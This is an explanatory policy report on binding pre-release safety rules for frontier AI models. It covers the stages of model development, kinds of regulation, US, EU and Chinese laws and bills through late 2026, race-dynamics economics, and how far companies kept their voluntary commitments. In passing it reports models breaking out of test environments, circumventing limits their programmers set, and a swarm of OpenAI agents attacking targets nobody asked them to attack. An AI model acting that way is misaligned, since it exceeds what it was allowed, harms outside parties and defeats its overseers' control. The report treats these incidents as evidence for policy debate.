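# Binding safety rules for frontier AI before release: the case for them, the case against, and what they would contain

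## Frontier models, the stages before release, and the rules that exist today

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. A few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Governments are debating whether to legally require these companies to meet safety requirements before they release a model, and a few have already put some requirements into law.

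The frontier moves every few months, so lawmakers need something they can measure. Most have chosen the amount of computation that goes into training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For the kind of model at issue here, a rough formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what the model has learned. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The factor of six is there because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how each parameter should change. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

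Training computation is only a loose measure of how dangerous a model is. The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead directs agencies to define a "covered frontier model" by classified tests of hacking ability.

### The life of a model

Work on a model starts with a plan for how many parameters it will have, how much text it will learn from, and how many chips will run for how long. The formula needs only the planned N and D, so a company knows roughly how large a training run will be before it begins. Developers also train small models first and extrapolate from them, which predicts a large model's average error on text quite well but its particular abilities much less well. There is no model to test at this point, but a rule could still apply, for instance by requiring notice of a large run or a security plan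 for the data centre.

Pretraining then takes weeks or months. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more likely. This repeats across trillions of tokens. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which they or an outside tester can examine before training ends. A thief could also copy a checkpoint, so a rule meant to prevent theft of a dangerous model has to apply from pretraining onwards.

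A model fresh from pretraining can reliably do little more than continue the text it receives. To make it useful, developers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Developers also train the model at this stage to refuse harmful requests. Further training can add a lot of ability, so tests on the pretrained model may understate what the finished one can do. One pretrained model can also yield several products, so a statute has to specify whether they count as one model or several.

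Staff often start using a model well before anyone outside the company does. They have it write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. Increasingly, it works as an agent, carrying out long sequences of actions on a computer with some access to the company's own systems. A developer can rely on a model for months without ever releasing or selling it. Some of the incidents that now worry legislators happened during tests or internal work. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their "models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

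Pre-release testing overlaps with all of these stages. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at exploiting software flaws, for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users, and for gaps in the safeguards. Most testers work for the developer, but some come from outside, including staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department. The accounting firm EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) reports that on 5 May 2026 the administration announced that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give CAISI access to models before release. Most proposals for pre-release rules concentrate on the testing stage because there is a nearly finished model to examine and the developer can still hold it back.

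The developer may next give selected outsiders access to the model. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, proved highly proficient at finding flaws in existing software. Klare (2026) recounted in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Anthropic and the administration at first sought to restrict access to it. Limited release lets defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. How much time defenders have depends on how soon competitors can match the model. According to Klare, AI experts soon recognised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or would have them shortly.

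General release makes the model available to anyone who signs up, through a product such as a chatbot or through a paid interface on which other companies build their own software. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, which makes a mistaken release partly reversible. Developers keep changing models after release, so a rule has to specify how large a change counts as a new release.

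Some developers also publish the model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it unsupervised and remove its refusals with a modest amount of further training. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so any check on it has to come before publication. Afterwards, the authorities can act only against the people who host or use the copies.

### What "before deployment" can mean

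Legislators and advocates often ask for safety checks "before deployment", and they do not all mean the same thing.

In AI rules, "before release" usually means before outsiders get the model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. The duties in the EU's AI Act apply when a company places a model on the EU market. China's rules on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop the technology without offering such a service.

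That still leaves a choice between limited and general release, and secondary accounts can easily blur the distinction. The June executive order provides for a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to the text in the Federal Register. Government access would therefore come before limited release, and general release would come later still. EY described the 30 days as coming before release, and Klare wrote of a review before public release. The order sets no minimum period. According to EY, an earlier draft specified 90 days.

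Some advocates use "before release" to also mean before the developer's own staff start using the model. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". A check before internal use would be harder to write into law than one before public release, because internal use has no launch date. A statute would have to define when internal use begins, perhaps as the first use by anyone outside the training team, or the first time the model gets access to sensitive systems.

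"Before release" could mean, at the earliest, before training. Few current proposals go that far, but some legal language covers that stage. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, has a definition of catastrophic risk that covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The definition therefore includes harm from a model that no outsider has used. It does not by itself require anyone to do anything before training, but other clauses can refer to it.

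A rule that applies early can in principle prevent more kinds of harm, including theft of the weights and accidents inside the company, but the regulator has less information at that stage. Before training, the regulator can see only a plan and an estimate of the training compute in FLOP. Test results are available before public release, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for months.

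### Four kinds of rule

Rules also differ in how much they leave to the developer. A voluntary commitment leaves the most, because no law requires the company to keep its promise. Ignoring such a commitment can still hurt a company, since the government is a large customer. According to EY, critics of the June order see risks for companies that decline its voluntary review, especially since national security agencies decide which models are covered.

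A duty to disclose requires developers to publish or report certain information. This often includes the developer's safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The law penalises developers for failing to disclose or for making false statements, but does not specify how safe a model has to be. A disclosure law can also require a company to follow its published framework, so that the state enforces a standard the company wrote.

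Under a duty to meet a standard, the law or a public authority determines what the developer must achieve. The standard may be precise, such as a given level of protection against theft, or general, such as a duty of care, which requires reasonable steps to prevent harm. The developer normally judges for itself whether it has met the standard and then goes ahead, and the authority can check or punish afterwards. ARI and its co-signatories want rules of this kind, set by the government, "not AI companies".

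Prior approval, or licensing, means that a developer must wait for an authority to approve a model before releasing it. A blocking power lets an authority forbid or delay a release that would otherwise go ahead. If the authority does nothing, the model stays unreleased under licensing but comes out under a blocking power. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the power to block, which need not involve a licence for every model.

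American state laws focus more on disclosure than other current rules do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, described the California, New York and Illinois laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act adds a general requirement that developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks. China's rules come closest to requiring approval before release. For many public AI services, companies must complete a security assessment and a filing with the authorities, and in practice they don't launch until the filing is accepted. These checks have mostly concerned the content of a model's answers, and much less its ability to hack or help make weapons, so the Chinese system is only a partial precedent for the rules being debated elsewhere.

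The June executive order is voluntary for developers, and it expressly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. A president could not easily go much further alone. EY judged that mandatory preclearance would probably need legislation, except for conditions the government attaches to its own purchases.

### Laws, orders and bills as of December 2026

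The European Union and China legislated first. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforce those duties with fines from August 2026, and gives developers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply.

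US states have moved ahead of Congress, but cautiously. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, subject to amendments that moved its start to January 2027. The Illinois legislature had passed its own bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), and by October AEI listed Illinois among the states with enacted laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. State laws therefore show that legislatures can turn existing company practice into a legal duty, but they give much less evidence about rules that would require companies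 to change what they do.

Ziosi and twelve co-authors argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California's choices in carrying out its law, SB 53, affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

Federal policy has changed direction in less than two years. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI, and a White House plan that July described AI as a race, mainly with China, and called for fewer regulations. Klare attributed the later shift partly to evidence of models circumventing limits programmers had set, and partly to Mythos. Trump signed the executive order in June, after the administration had shelved one draft over its possible effect on innovation. A White House accord, also voluntary, followed on 29 September.

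| Instrument | Date | Stage reached | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force 1 August 2024 | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes, from that date |
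| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | Enacted by October 2026 | Yes, once in effect |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Issued July 2023 | In force since 15 August 2023 | Yes, for services to the mainland public |
| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | In effect | No; it directs federal agencies |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Agreed | No |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026; revised November 2026 | Referred to two House committees; not enacted | No |
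| SAFE AI Act | Outline of 19 November 2026 | Outline published; bill text still to come | No |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Reported in mid-September 2026 | No bipartisan agreement by 29 September; not enacted | No |

Congress has passed none of the federal bills. The FRONTIER Act has the most formal standing. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first released the Great American AI Act, a draft of more than 250 pages on general AI policy. In July they introduced its part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an entry in a legislative database, records the bill's referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology.

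By mid-September no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to advance, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Bipartisan sponsorship had not settled the dispute over pre-emption, or whether federal law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among safety advocates and some Democrats. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, who include the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, take the opposite position and describe their proposal as a floor on which states can build, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

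Senate negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, told reporters that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

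Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, as Newsweek reported in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and bills left over from the outgoing Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

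## Arguments for and against making safety a legal duty

Frontier developers already test their models before release, and a disaster would hurt them too. Supporters of a law therefore have to explain why developers would still take too little care without one. The usual explanations are that much of the harm falls on outsiders, that caution puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, that developers know things the public does not, and that some harm is permanent. Opponents dispute parts of this, but they mainly doubt that legislators can write a useful rule now, or that controlling models is the best way to protect people.

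### Harm that falls on outsiders

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. Much of the harm falls on patients, who may never have dealt with the company that built the model. Economists call such harm an externality. A company that considers only its own finances will stop spending on safety once another dollar saves it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would have prevented a hundred dollars of harm to patients.

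Lawsuits can correct this by making the company pay. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, how likely the victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run. Ability to pay matters a great deal for frontier AI. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would therefore turn down a $200 million safeguard that removed the risk entirely. Victims of an AI-assisted attack may also never learn which model the attacker used, so they would not know which developer to sue.

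The externality argument is much weaker for everyday harms, because a developer can afford to compensate a customer for a faulty answer and the customer knows whom to sue. The argument therefore supports a rule about disasters but gives little support to a general code for AI products.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to putting the burden on toolmakers at all. They argue that when a government restricts releases, it burdens companies whose tools someone else might misuse, and the public loses access to those tools. The objection is serious where the danger is misuse, but it has less force when a developer's own agents break into outside systems during a test, because there is no malicious third party to pursue.

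### The race between developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that competition may lead companies to invest too little in responsible development, even where customers, courts and regulators reward it. A company that is sure of reaching the market first can take as much care as those rewards justify, but a company with a rival close behind may lose the market if it takes that much care.

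A game with two companies shows the mechanism. Each company is about to release a model and can either be careful or rush. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gains 5, B gains 5; expected public harm 0 | A gains 2, B gains 8; expected public harm 5 |
| **A rushes** | A gains 8, B gains 2; expected public harm 5 | A gains 4, B gains 4; expected public harm 10 |

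If company B is careful, company A gains 8 by rushing and 5 by being careful. If B rushes, A gains 4 by rushing and 2 by being careful. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both rush. Each gains 4 when each could have gained 5, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The public also faces expected harm of 10 instead of none, so the companies' combined gains minus that harm fall from 10 to −2.

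A mutual promise to be careful would not change the result, since each company would still gain by breaking it, but a penalty can. Let F be the expected penalty for rushing, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Rushing against a careful rival now brings 8 − F, which is less than the 5 from being careful once F exceeds 3. Rushing against a rival that also rushes brings 4 − F, which is less than the 2 from being careful once F exceeds 2. Being careful is therefore the better choice whatever the other company does if F is above 3. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine itself has to exceed 12. If F is between 2 and 3, one company could profitably rush while the other held back, and the careful one would lose the market.

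Companies also do better under an effective rule, getting 5 each instead of 4. A company can therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest and still be right that the public would benefit. Liability could also discourage rushing. Each company that rushes causes expected harm of 5, so it would do better by being careful if it expected to compensate victims for more than three-fifths of that harm.

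The game leaves out reputation. Developers release many models, and a reputation for care can help them recruit staff and win customers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long relied on this effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. In the game, a reputation worth more than 3 would make the law unnecessary. Amodei believes the effect is strong, but he accepts that the race to the bottom is real and wants legislation anyway.

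Customers may also pay for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally led the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider could still invest too little, because it did not receive the full value of the safety it created. Frontier developers, which the proposed rules would cover, are in the provider's position, so they may invest too little in safety despite customer demand.

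The game also leaves out companies' fear of a disaster that would ruin them all. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this fear with two firms that continually choose how fast to advance. The risk of disaster rises as their capabilities get further ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Rivalry alone therefore does not prove that a law is necessary. But the firms in this model consider only their own lost profits, so they may accept a risk that the public would not.

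*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always play safe earn 59 in total expected payoff, and two who always play unsafe earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. The safe pair earns more only if the risk of ruin exceeds about 13 percent. The paper also finds that falling behind drives players to play unsafely. If companies behave like the players, those trying to catch up are the most tempted to cut corners, and a rule covering only the current leader would not cover them.

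*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) modelled three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies raced, the period lasted 18 months and the chance of catastrophe was 75 percent. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, it lasted 69 months and the chance fell to 4.1 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then worked out what they implied, so these figures are not forecasts.

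The model's comparisons between policies are more useful than its absolute risk estimates. When one company in Gan's model slowed down alone, its rivals slowed by less, so much of the benefit disappeared. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, cut the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent. Gan concluded that the White House accord would not slow the race because it provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. If the model is roughly right, testing rules that don't limit the pace of development would solve only part of the problem.

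### What developers know and the public does not

A developer knows its own test results, near misses and unfinished safeguards, while customers, insurers and legislators see mostly what it chooses to publish. If outsiders cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, the careful one gets little reward for spending more on safety, which weakens the case for relying on reputation instead of a law.

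Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to restrain each other. In one version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deployment. A longer delay let a firm build a bigger lead before its rival noticed, so the firm gained more by abandoning restraint.

Someone who accepts all of this could still want only a disclosure law, which would address the secrecy directly without requiring the government to decide how safe a model must be. But a company's report is only as informative as the tests it chose to run. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework from June 2026, would therefore add independent evaluators and regular risk reports to what California and New York already require. Even a complete and honest report cannot keep a dangerous model off the market unless someone has the power or the duty to act on it.

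### Harm that cannot be undone

A developer cannot recall published model weights the way a carmaker can recall faulty brakes, and no court can compensate people killed in an epidemic. When a mistake would be permanent, waiting has a value of its own because it preserves the company's choice about whether to release, which is lost once the weights are published.

Delay helps only if researchers learn something from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced ones go wrong. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are good subjects for that research. In Gan's model, each additional month of safety research cuts the hazard still ahead by about 8 percent but also adds a month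 of exposure to the systems already in use, so delay would increase the risk if researchers learned nothing.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and AI may lead to other cures sooner. This is a strong argument against a long halt, but a weaker one against a few weeks of testing.

Opponents also doubt that holding a model back achieves much when others will soon match it. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. The irreversibility argument is strongest when a developer is about to publish weights with a dangerous ability that no public model yet has, because withholding weights protects hardly anyone once equivalent ones are in circulation.

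### What regulators can know, and when

Regulators also have an information problem. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) showed that neither lawsuits nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount. Some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay, and regulators do not know enough about each risk, so they will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. This lack of knowledge is particularly severe in frontier AI, where most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

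A regulator can get some of that knowledge from others by requiring developers to produce the evidence and hiring or licensing outside specialists to check it. But it still needs enough expertise to recognise a bad test.

Deciding when to legislate is hard because a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. A legislature that acts early may regulate the wrong thing, and one that waits may have little influence left.

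In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Kevin Frazier (2026) emphasised the danger of acting early and quoted Amodei's own warning that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things". Frazier's example was proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and people may learn to ignore them along with more important notices. Chatbot reminders are very different from tests for hacking ability, so the example is only weak evidence against pre-release testing. Frazier proposed collecting data on whether a law works and including a sunset clause, so that the law expires unless legislators renew it. Both measures would suit a testing law as well as a reminder law.

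The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that policymakers need not choose between detailed regulations and waiting, because they can encourage companies to develop their risk management quickly and keep revising it. That was sensible advice when nobody had much experience with the risks. By late 2026, the best approach depends on the risk. Models have broken into real systems, so legislators can base hacking tests on actual incidents. They have less evidence about loss of control, so a detailed rule there would be more likely to target the wrong thing.

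### What existing law already covers

Some opponents think new duties are largely redundant. AI companies are already subject to the law on negligence, contracts, fraud and computer crime, and courts can apply it to new facts without a new statute. Shavell's later paper *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) gives this view some support. Shavell pointed out that under liability the state does not have to estimate harm in advance, because injurers pay for the harm that occurs. In Shavell's model, the best policy is to use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for the injurers whom nobody sues.

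By the same logic, a safety statute should concentrate on harms the courts cannot handle, which for frontier AI means damage too large for any company to pay for and attacks that nobody can trace to a particular model. Existing law is a good reason to keep a new statute narrow, but not to reject one, because the statute's supporters worry most about the cases that existing law handles worst.

### Resilience instead of control

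A more fundamental objection is that legislators are regulating the wrong people. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and gave people time to adapt. Because nobody can be sure how AI will develop, they favoured policies that would help in many different futures. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

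Kapoor and Narayanan's main alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best example is the history of computer security. Internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and people responded with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Software that finds flaws faster than any human has been freely available for years, and it has mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best and can examine them more closely. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

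They apply the same approach to biological weapons. An attacker who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, and both measures work just as well against an attacker who never used AI.

They also argue that controlling access to models is brittle. Nuclear non-proliferation relies on enriched uranium being hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, so a government determined to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access, and perhaps research. If a technical advance made powerful models cheap to train, these controls could fail all at once, leaving a society that had neglected its other defences exposed. They wrote partly in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is different because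 its abilities can surprise even its developers.

Thompson's point is a difficulty for the case for resilience, because it is hard to prepare for an ability that nobody has foreseen. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is also slow to build, since it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government has a weak record on all of these. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) found that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. This evidence suggests that resilience cannot yet replace binding safety rules.

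The position is also more compatible with pre-release rules than its opposition to "extraordinary" intervention suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan support requirements for transparency and auditing. They also wrote that the voluntary testing the White House was then considering could give defenders time to prepare if done well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called for a broad range of defences, of which resilience is the most neglected, and said they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They mainly object to licensing and to restrictions on open-weight models. A testing requirement would serve their aims quite well if it gave hospitals a few more weeks to patch their systems.

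### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their positions

Two of the companies that a safety law would cover have moved towards supporting one. In 2025 Anthropic supported only transparency laws. Amodei later explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He identified this problem as the Collingridge dilemma and argued that disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later.

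By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence existed, mainly because of what Claude Mythos could do to computer security. The essay called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a release on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism. Amodei compared this to aviation, where an aircraft has to pass inspection before it carries passengers.

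In September Amodei went further and called for the industry to slow down. AI had begun to accelerate AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. At the end of November he proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) summarised in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

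1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices.
4. A "speed limit", possibly a waiting period, prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
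5. Legislation moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The June proposal was mostly about finished models. The November proposal also covers training and internal use, and its last two principles are more about how fast the industry moves than about the safety of any one product.

OpenAI came to support binding rules less directly. Axios (2025) reported in March that the leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to talking about growth and beating China, and interviewed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's plans for the Trump era. By mid-2026 OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* backed state laws on transparency and reporting. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national requirements before it adjourned, including common tests, independent assessment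 and incident reporting. He wrote that AI agents could now do some research tasks that take skilled people several days, and that this called for more than voluntary commitments. He also acknowledged that OpenAI was now supporting some California bills it had previously declined to endorse. By November the company was preparing a campaign for mandatory "speed limits" of its own, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

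### Do the reasons depend on who gives them?

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a great deal of money at stake, and observers have been suspicious of their motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that while OpenAI was praising state legislation, its president was helping to fund a political group that wants federal law to override state AI laws.

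Some of the companies' reasons hold up regardless of their interests. Amodei argues that one defecting company is enough to endanger the public, however careful the others are. That follows from the structure of the race, and academic economists with no stake in Anthropic have reached similar conclusions. The Hugging Face incident had an outside victim, and METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of it, so the evidence doesn't come only from a company's account of itself.

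The claim that AI is rapidly accelerating AI research is harder to check, because the companies hold much of the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. Their finding is compatible with Lehane's narrower claim about tasks lasting several days, and Lehane agrees that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening yet. Still, the argument for speed limits relies more on the companies' own claims than the argument for testing does.

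Self-interest is most likely to affect the details of the rules. Lehane wants them to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", which would spare start-ups but also let OpenAI help define the group. A limit on the pace of the whole industry would slow the leading company's growth somewhat, but also make it harder for anyone to overtake it.

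## What voluntary commitments have delivered

Reputation and self-interest might make frontier developers careful without a law, and more than three years of voluntary commitments offer some evidence on whether they do. Developers made commitments to the White House in 2023 and again in September 2026, signed others at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and published their own safety frameworks. The largest companies have done much of what they promised, most reliably where it was easy or useful to them anyway. They have been least reliable on the most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous to handle.

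### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September. The White House announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined, which brought the total to 16. The companies promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders probe models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, a practice known as red-teaming
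2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
7. research the risks AI poses to society
8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection

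The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under both versions, a company could keep selling its existing models without applying the commitments to them. The commitments had no deadlines, no one assigned to check compliance, and no penalties, although the Federal Trade Commission can in principle pursue a company that deceives consumers about its practices. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

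Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Some had already signed the White House commitments, while others, including France's Mistral, China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) and South Korea's Samsung and Naver, had not. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. Unlike the 2023 commitments, these gave outsiders a deadline and a document to check. But each company chose its own thresholds, and again nobody could penalise it for exceeding them or missing the deadline.

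Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit. Under these frameworks, a model that reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, needs stronger safeguards, like tighter security around its weights or filters that block certain answers. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to wait. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it does not stop them from publishing a weaker one.

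### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, then looked for evidence up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 363 (76 percent), and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

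The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four (13 percent). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their high scores partly reflect things they would have done anyway.

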